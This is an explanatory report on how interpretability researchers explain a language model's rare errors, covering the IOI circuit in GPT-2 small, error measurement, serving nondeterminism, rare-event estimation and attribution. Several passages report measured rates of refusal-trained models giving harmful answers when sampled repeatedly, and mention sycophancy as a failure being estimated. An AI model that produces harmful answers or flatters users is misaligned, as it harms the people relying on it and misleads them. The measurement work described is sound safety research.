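# Explaining a model's rare errors when its typical behavior is correct

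## What it means to explain a rare error

Interpretability research studies the inside of a neural network to find out why it produces its outputs. Most of its results on language models concern typical behavior. Researchers choose a task that a model nearly always gets right, then look for the internal parts that produce the right answers. A rare error is a wrong answer to a kind of question that the model usually answers correctly, and an explanation of the correct answers may or may not also explain the error.

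GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, makes errors simple enough to study closely. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be Sara, but the model rates Courtney higher. The paper reports 884 errors on 100,000 prompts of the same form, a rate just under 0.9%. So the model has some way of finding the right name, and explaining this error means identifying what overrides it on this prompt.

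The same problem arises with much larger systems. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative model picks one word over another, or why it "occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate". His concern is partly practical. A few mistakes in finance or safety-critical work can do great harm, and companies hold back from using a model there when they cannot bound its errors.

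### How a transformer arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. When only two answers matter, researchers often look at the logit difference, which is one score minus the other. Sara's logit minus Courtney's is positive when the model scores the correct name higher and negative when it makes an error. In this report, "error" means an output that differs from the correct answer under a stated rule, which here is that the person named only once receives the gift.

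Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for each token of the prompt, and this list, the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12. Each layer contains attention heads (also 12 in GPT-2 small) and one block called an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives each earlier token a weight, and copies material from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The MLP transforms what is already at a position. Heads and MLPs alike add their output to the stream, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

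final state = starting values of the token + the sum of everything the heads and MLPs wrote.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this additive form lets researchers divide a computation into contributions from single parts. But the parts are not independent, because a late head's input includes the output of earlier heads, and a small change early on can alter what the late head copies.

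Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the internal activity that track one concept and change the model's behavior when strengthened or suppressed. One tool for finding them is the transcoder, a trained replacement for an MLP that computes roughly the same output through a few active features that are easier to interpret. Because the match is only approximate, a transcoder can reproduce the MLP's output well in general and still lose the detail that produced a rare error. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to detect some property from internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

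A circuit is a small part of the network that someone proposes as the mechanism for a task. Testing the proposal means interfering with the network. Ablation replaces the activity of a part with an average, or with its activity on another input, to see what depends on it. (Setting the activity to zero is the crude version, and it can mislead, because later parts may rely on the usual average level.) Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. The measured effect is a subtraction:

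effect = logit difference in the ordinary run − logit difference in the patched run.

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the output with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two outputs match.

### The indirect object identification task

The hospital sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that interpretability researchers have used since *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right continuation is Mary. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference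 of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Their explanation has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer later heads, called Name Movers, away from the repeated name. The Name Movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

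The three steps, if followed exactly, always give the right name. They don't refer to bones or hospitals, and on the prompt about Sara and Courtney they give Sara. They are an excellent summary of what GPT-2 small does on 99% of prompts, but they cannot fully explain an error. The circuit itself is more complicated than the summary and leaves more room for mistakes. Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently push against the right name, and backup heads that take over the copying when the usual Name Movers are ablated. They also reported that the circuit failed their most demanding checks.

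### Rare across inputs and rare across samples

Two very different models can both have a 1% error rate. One fails every time on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the rest, so its errors are rare across inputs. The other draws each token at random according to its probabilities and fails in 1 run out of 100 on any prompt, which makes its errors rare across samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have a useful quantity for keeping the two apart, the elicitation probability: the chance that one particular query produces a given behavior. Call it p when the behavior is an error. In the first model p is 1 on a few prompts and 0 elsewhere, and in the second it is 0.01 everywhere. The average is the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the corresponding split for test scores, between prediction noise (the same question, different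 answers on reruns) and data noise (which questions happened to be in the test). For answers that are simply right or wrong, the law of total variance gives

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across prompts.

The total is 0.0099 for both models, but it comes entirely from the second term in the first model and entirely from the first term in the second model. In real models, both terms contribute, and some prompts have error rates of 30% or 60%.

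The explanation needed depends on whether an error is rare across prompts or across samples. Zhang and colleagues compare the two names' logits and take the higher, so the result is Courtney on every run, and an explanation has to find what sets this prompt apart from others like it. When an error is rare across samples, the prompt is the same in the good runs and the bad ones. If the answer is a single token, the internal activity and the logits are the same too, so the only thing left to explain is why the wrong token had a probability of 1% rather than 0.1%. In longer answers, the internal activity of two runs differs once they have sampled different tokens, so one can ask which early token led to the wrong answer.

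### Why a good average can hide every error

Researchers usually judge a circuit by an average over many prompts. The table shows, with invented numbers, how such a score can look when the circuit is wrong about every error. In this example, the model errs on 10 of 1,000 IOI prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 990 | +3.6 | +3.5 | 990 of 990 |
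| Model errs | 10 | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 1,000 | +3.56 (mean) | +3.48 (mean) | 990 of 1,000 |

The circuit recovers 98% of the model's mean logit difference and gives the same answer 99% of the time. It reproduces none of the errors. There is no trick in the numbers, because overall agreement is a weighted sum:

overall agreement = (1 − error rate) × correct agreement + error rate × error agreement.

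Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. If the model's error rate is 1%, error agreement can change overall agreement by at most one percentage point, so a circuit can have high overall agreement and still miss most of the errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit misses most of GPT-2 small's errors.

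Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit's output differs greatly from the full model's, whether or not the model is right. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst of these. They paired 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity, and ranked the million results by how much the outputs differed. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. They guess that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when such a word appears. A second circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year, did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. The problem therefore varies by circuit, and detecting it requires looking at individual cases.

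*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) argues for building a separate circuit for the one prompt of interest, because a circuit for a general skill does not show why a model answered a particular query as it did. But on the IOI task, with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, a circuit found from a single prompt by the standard method recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit found by averaging over the dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez went on to develop better methods for single prompts. They attribute the gap partly to noise in single-prompt scores, which averaging dilutes. However, a connection that matters a great deal on one prompt and hardly at all on others looks just like noise in an average, so averaging may also remove the cause of a rare error from the circuit.

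How much single cases differ from the average depends on the size of the components examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks, in five models, and then kept the parts that occurred in at least half of a task's examples. For whole heads and MLP blocks, this shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. For individual neurons, it covered only 3.9% and 4.5%. Some of that variation could be the noise that Wu and Barez describe. But the high overlap among heads and blocks is less reassuring than it seems. Ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own, so those parts may be shared because nearly every task needs them.

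### Four tests of an explanation

Instead of relying on an average, one can judge an explanation of an error by whether it reproduces the exact wrong answer, identifies a change that removes the error, predicts errors nobody has seen yet, and supports a repair that leaves correct answers alone. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability claims and hold that no single one suffices. Each of these four tests is also insufficient alone, because something that explains very little can pass any one of them.

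To test reproduction, Zhang and colleagues run the circuit with the rest of the network ablated and score it against the model's own choice, not the correct answer. A circuit therefore fails if it outputs Sara on the hospital prompt or, on tasks with more than two candidates, if it outputs a different wrong answer from the model's. They call this test necessary but not sufficient, and one of their controls shows why. Feeding a circuit replacement activity taken from error cases raised its error agreement, but uniformly shifting the output scores toward the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors, even though such a shift doesn't depend on whether a prompt mentions hospitals or bones.

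Removing an error can provide causal evidence for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues added attention heads to the published circuit until it reproduced 137 errors that it had missed before. Without changing the prompt, they then gave those heads the activity they would have picked up if the object had been a snack. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The result is good evidence that the object word contributes, though, as they say, it does not show which property of the object matters. More generally, an intervention can remove an error without touching its cause. When the wrong name wins by 0.4, any nudge of more than 0.4 toward the right name is enough. Barez and colleagues make the point that changing a behavior is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. This kind of test can also miss a true cause, because the output may hardly change if backup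 heads take over for an ablated part.

If an explanation is right, it should let someone pick out new prompts on which the model will fail, before running them. This test is harder to pass with an explanation fitted after the fact. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a score for this, the accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. For rare errors, accuracy should be counted separately on the errors themselves, because a person who always predicts that the model will be right is correct 99% of the time at a 1% error rate. Prediction can also succeed without identifying a mechanism. For example, a detector that flags answers with a narrow margin may catch many errors without explaining why the margin was narrow. An explanation can also be true of one error but predict few others, if the cause is peculiar to that prompt.

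Repair is the most obviously useful test of an explanation. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez imagines a doctor who sees from an explanation that a model has attributed a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, an assumption that does not fit this patient's group. The doctor asks for a correction that makes the model drop the assumption for such patients but still consider iron deficiency in others. The proposal is untested, but it rightly emphasizes side effects. When errors are rare, even slight damage to correct behavior can outweigh a repair. GPT-2 small got 99,116 of the 100,000 IOI prompts right, so a repair that fixed all 884 errors and spoiled 0.9% of the right answers would leave the model slightly worse than before. Even a repair without side effects is limited evidence for the explanation, since further training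 on the failed prompts might fix them without anyone knowing what was wrong. A failed repair does not refute the explanation either. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism correctly, confirm it by intervention, and still be unable to control the behavior reliably.

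## Checking that the error is real and measuring how often it happens

Researchers should check that a model actually made an error before looking inside it for the cause. The answer key may be wrong, or a faulty server may have garbled the output. In either case, a search through attention heads will find no cause or, worse, a false one.

### Auditing the reference answer

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as a model improves. Suppose that a model is wrong on 1% of questions and that the key is also wrong on 1%, independently of the model. On 10,000 questions, the model makes about 99 errors where the key is right. It also gives about 99 right answers where the key is wrong, and these count as errors too. Half of the apparent errors are spurious. If e is the model's error rate and k is the key's,

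spurious share = k(1 − e) / [k(1 − e) + e(1 − k)], or roughly k / (k + e) when both are small.

If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, about 75% of this model's apparent errors are spurious, compared with only 11% for a model that gets a fifth of the questions wrong. A key that is good enough for ranking weak models can therefore be useless for studying a strong model's errors.

A good model has few enough apparent errors for people to read them all. It helps to show the reviewer the model's answer and the answer key's in random order, without saying which is which, and to let the reviewer accept both or neither. The reviewer should also read a sample of the answers that passed, because the model and the key may both be wrong in the same way.

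Some tasks have no separate answer key because the program that generates the prompts also sets the answers. The IOI task is one of these, and its scoring rule needs checking because it compares only the two names. A person completing "Courtney gave a bone to" might well write "the dog". An explanation of the error therefore explains why GPT-2 small preferred Courtney over Sara, but not necessarily what it would have written on its own.

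Free-form answers need a grader, which is often another model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score answers from 0 to 1, and counts a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. In one of their tests, Jones and colleagues check whether a keyword such as "bleach" appears anywhere in an answer about making chlorine gas. A warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners would also contain the keyword, and they describe their measures as proxies. Even a very good grader is likely to make some mistakes over many runs. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one flag, so somebody has to read the flagged answers.

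### Rerunning the prompt

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Rerunning a failed prompt many times at both settings shows which kind of rarity is involved. If the error recurs every time at temperature 0 and most of the time at temperature 1, it is rare across inputs. An error that never appears at temperature 0 and turns up in 2% of runs at temperature 1 is rare across samples. (With long answers one can also restart from the middle, to find the step at which good and bad runs part.)

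The run that first drew attention to the prompt should not count toward the estimate, since somebody picked it out because it failed. For a whole collection of errors, a single rerun of each is already informative. With p again standing for the chance that a particular prompt produces an error,

expected share of errors that recur = average of p² / average of p.

If a model always fails on 1 prompt in 100, a prompt that failed once will fail again with probability 1. If it instead fails in 1 run out of 100 on any prompt, that probability is 0.01. In the second case, if 10,000 prompts produce 100 errors, rerunning those 100 failed prompts will produce only about one error, even though nothing has been changed.

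Testing only at temperature 0 can greatly understate how many requests a model sometimes fails on. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from grader mistakes of the kind just described, but those mistakes would have to vary a lot between models to explain why the results differ so much.

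### Ruling out causes outside the weights

Identical prompts often give different outputs even at temperature 0, where the outputs should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

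The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' traffic therefore changes the logits very slightly. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result, which rules out the popular explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. With replacement programs that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds in a test on a smaller model where the ordinary software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic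 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Rounding differences this small can change a choice only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. The weights produce the near tie, and the server's load determines which token is chosen. If "New York City" had been a wrong answer, it would have looked like an error with a 0.8% rate, close to GPT-2 small's rate on the IOI task, and a researcher replaying the prompt alone on one machine might never have seen it. It makes sense to check the logit difference first. If it is no larger than the rounding differences between runs, there is no point in searching for a mechanism that made the model choose one token over the other on that occasion, though one can still ask why the two were so close.

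Serving faults can do much more damage than rounding. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September of that year. From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Many of the requests sent to the wrong servers may still have received good answers. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

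The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. A user who tried again would probably have hit the same fault, and could easily have concluded that the model always failed on that kind of question. Trying the same model through a different company would have shown that it didn't. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

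The other two faults affected the choice of tokens. A configuration error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. It caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes drop the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer who was struck by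 the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline, this time in products built around the model, to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A new instruction told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, which contributed to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Developers who used the models through the API were unaffected because none of these changes applied there. At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems.

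Explaining an error starts with saving everything that reached the model, including hidden instructions, settings and earlier turns, along with the time and the platform. The next step is to replay exactly that input through a different route. If the model's weights are open, investigators can also rerun it at higher numerical precision. Outsiders studying a closed model can't do this, so they can't fully rule out a serving fault as the cause of an error they saw once.

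### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the error does not come back. How many clean runs does it take before one can call it rare, or gone? If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

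Suppose a model once gave the wrong dose for a drug, and a tester reruns the prompt 300 times at the temperature used in the product without seeing a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3/300, or 1%. The test doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%, since a model with exactly that rate would complete 300 runs without a failure about 1 time in 20. A model with a rate of 0.5% would do so 22% of the time, so if users ask the question 2,000 times a day, the test result is compatible with 10 wrong doses daily. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

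In the Feynman experiment, only 8 of the 1,000 completions said "New York City", so a test of 100 completions would have had about a 45% chance of missing it. Comparing two rare rates takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has halved a 1% failure rate, one needs roughly 4,700 runs before the change and as many after it.

The bound also depends on what the runs have in common. Three hundred reruns of one prompt limit the failure rate on that prompt only. If the tester runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the errors are rare across inputs, all ten runs of a prompt give the same result. The effective number of runs is then 30, and the bound is 10%. Sticky routing also lowers the effective number, because runs in the same session share a server. The same bound applies to the audit of an answer key. In the example with 10,000 questions, about 9,800 answers passed.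 If a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds no mistake, there could still be 98 undetected errors among the rest, as many as the audit of the failures confirmed.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

A failure rate of one in a million is out of reach of ordinary testing, but a developer whose model answers a billion questions would like to know it. Importance sampling is the classic way to estimate such a rate. One draws samples from a different source, q, that produces the rare event much more often than the real source, p, and gives each sample a weight to correct for the difference:

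estimated rate = average over samples from q of [p(x) / q(x)], counting only samples x in which the event occurs.

If 50 of 500 samples from q show the event, and each of the 50 is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to find a handful of cases.

Angell and colleagues apply this to errors that are rare across samples. For q, they use the same model, steered by adding a direction to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. If the steered and original models differ too much, a few samples get enormous weights and dominate the average. To prevent this, they blend the two models' probabilities at each token or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary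 samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are closer to ordinary wrong answers than harmful answers are.

The method depends on finding a steering direction that produces the same kind of error that the original model makes on rare occasions. If steering produces a different kind, few samples will be relevant, and the estimate will usually be too low, with nothing to show that it is wrong. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different way of sampling rare completions, which can work through an ordinary API without access to the weights.

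Measuring errors that are rare across inputs requires sampling prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model gives a chosen token the highest score when the prompt's tokens are drawn at random from a specified distribution. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

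Two of their methods used importance sampling, with gradients showing which input tokens would raise the target's score. One adjusted each position in the prompt separately. The other made a series of single-token replacements, so it could pick up combinations of tokens. This second method did better on the larger models.

Activation extrapolation is an alternative that doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the rare output. Its main version records the model's final internal state on n ordinary prompts and splits each state into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how many of the resulting n² artificial states would produce the target. With 65,536 real states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method's weak point is its assumption that the two parts vary independently.

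Importance sampling performed best, followed by extrapolation, and both beat naive sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because a search for triggering prompts can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, but the probability of getting that code is the same as drawing it at random.

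Their ranking has not fully held up. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that triggered them. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

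At each stage, Parulekar and Liu's own method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. Six stages that each keep a tenth of the states correspond to a probability of one in a million. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. These results cover only single tokens in very small models, so none of these methods can yet estimate how often a current system makes, say, an arithmetic mistake.

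Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst prompts in a modest test instead of searching for rare ones. They estimate p for each test prompt and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that in the upper tail this score often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

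They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so it is less likely to give developers false reassurance.

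The forecast assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the test prompts and that later prompts come from the same source. A failure with a separate cause may break the first assumption. If a test of GPT-2 small had left out bones and snacks, its ten worst prompts would have given no information about them. Ten points are also few, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can change with the test set.

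The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, now hopes to derive such probabilities from a network's structure. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete result so far. Its algorithm starts from a mathematical description of the input distribution (its averages, its correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a bell curve) and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network.

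The algorithm was tested on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, where the rare event was a value above a fixed threshold. The same amount of computation allowed 5,695 sampling runs, so sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it outperformed every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

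However, these networks had random weights and no attention heads. Wu and colleagues expect that a trained network would have to be treated as part structure and part randomness, and that identifying the structure would probably require a record of the training. They have not yet shown how to do this, and the cause of a language model's rare error is likely to be in the structure.

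## Finding which words and internal parts produced the wrong answer

Once researchers have confirmed an error, they can use attribution to look for the parts of the prompt and the network that produced it. Attribution divides responsibility for one output among input tokens, internal parts or training examples. It can work from a single failed prompt, so it avoids the averaging that hides rare errors, but a single prompt also gives researchers little to check the result against.

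### Choosing two tokens to compare

Attribution starts at the first wrong token. A wrong answer can be hundreds of tokens long, with most of them reasonable given what came before. For example, if a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 10 to get 64, the addition is correct and only the 54 needs explaining.

The researcher then picks a contrast token, which would have led to a correct answer from the same point, and subtracts:

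Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the contrast token.

On the hospital prompt, Δ is Courtney's logit minus Sara's. This reverses the earlier order, so Δ is positive when the model errs. Attributing Courtney's logit alone would highlight everything that makes a person's name likely after "gave a bone to", and most of that favors Sara just as much. Subtracting Sara's logit cancels what the two names share. The choice of contrast token also determines what the attribution explains. With "the" in place of "Sara", the same method would explain why the model preferred a name to "the dog".

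A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final state, h, with a list of output weights for that token, u. So

Δ = h · (u for the wrong token − u for the contrast token).

Because the final state is a sum, this formula already gives each part's direct contribution to the error, apart from the rescaling. Finding indirect contributions, which pass through later heads and MLPs, requires tracing the difference back through the network layer by layer.

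When an error is rare across samples, the wrong token usually has a lower logit than the correct one, so Δ is negative. Attribution can then show what gave the wrong token enough probability to be sampled occasionally, but not why it was sampled on that run.

### Passing the difference back through the network

The simplest method is gradient times input. The gradient is the rate at which Δ changes when some number x inside the network changes slightly, and the score is

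relevance of x = x × (gradient of Δ with respect to x).

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that multiplying the gradient by each part's activity picks out the parts that contributed to an output. The gradient alone picks out the parts that could most easily cause the output, including some that were inactive at the time.

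Gradients can mislead when part of the network has saturated. Suppose an output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If x is 3, the gradient is zero, so x gets no relevance even though the whole output depends on it. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplying by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 1/3, so x gets a relevance of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole output. This method requires many more gradient calculations, and its result depends on the baseline.

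Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with Δ at the output and distributes it backward, as "relevance", one layer at a time. If a unit's output of 4 is the sum of contributions of 3 and 1, three quarters of its relevance goes to the first source and one quarter to the second. Attention and other nonlinear steps need special rules, which differ between variants of LRP. One variant for transformers, AttnLRP, drops the requirement that the relevance in each layer add up exactly to Δ. It can be computed in a single backward pass, as a modified form of gradient times input.

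The result is a score for every token in the prompt, usually shown as a heat map. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model toward the wrong token, and those with negative scores pushed it toward the contrast token.

An attribution graph also shows the path that relevance takes through the model's layers to the prediction. In the version that Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, each node is the model's internal state at one token position in one layer. To find the edges into a node, they hold its gradient fixed and apply gradient times input again, this time to the states in an earlier layer. They discard nodes with very little relevance, keep the strongest edges that together carry 85% of the relevance between two layers, and drop everything with no path to the final prediction.

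### A test on four benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tried this on errors that models make on widely used tests, whereas earlier work had mostly used short, artificial prompts. They generated answers at temperature 0, mostly with the smallest model in the open Qwen3 family (0.6 billion parameters).

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures collected | Share usable for attribution | Average length in tokens |
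|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four stronger language models proposed locations for the first wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%.

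To choose the contrast token, they went through the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens and took the first that would lead to a better continuation. If none would, they checked a larger Qwen3 model's top ten, and if that also failed, a person chose one. Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token then had to bring the answer back to a correct course. Δ also had to exceed 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the contrast token, because a change in numerical precision can shift Δ by about 0.5.

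Most failures could not be used. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds were excluded because no contrast token corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, the procedure could not identify a first wrong token in 43% of failures. The remaining failures are those that changing one token can correct, and these suit the method best. It is also unclear how many remained, because the percentages in the table imply about 145 usable failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus combined, but an appendix meant to analyze all of them lists 57.

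On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the annotators could explain most of the usable failures from the heat map alone. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little relevance on a word that should have mattered. In one IFEval case, the user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have strongly negative relevance, pushing the model toward "and", as it does in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

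Tan and colleagues describe the instruction as underweighted, but their own comparison of methods gives some reason to doubt this. On the same error, a plain gradient method put the most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If "commas" was important to the smaller model but did not make a comma less likely, mentioning commas may have made one more likely. This would be a different failure from ignoring the instruction and would need a different remedy.

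The opposite pattern, too much relevance on an irrelevant token, was common in code and agent tasks. One EvalPlus problem asks for the even digits between `a` and `b`. Its examples include a case where `a` is larger, so the program should start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B's program starts from `a`, and the heat map shows high relevance on `(a` in the function's opening line. That token contributes much less in Qwen3-8B.

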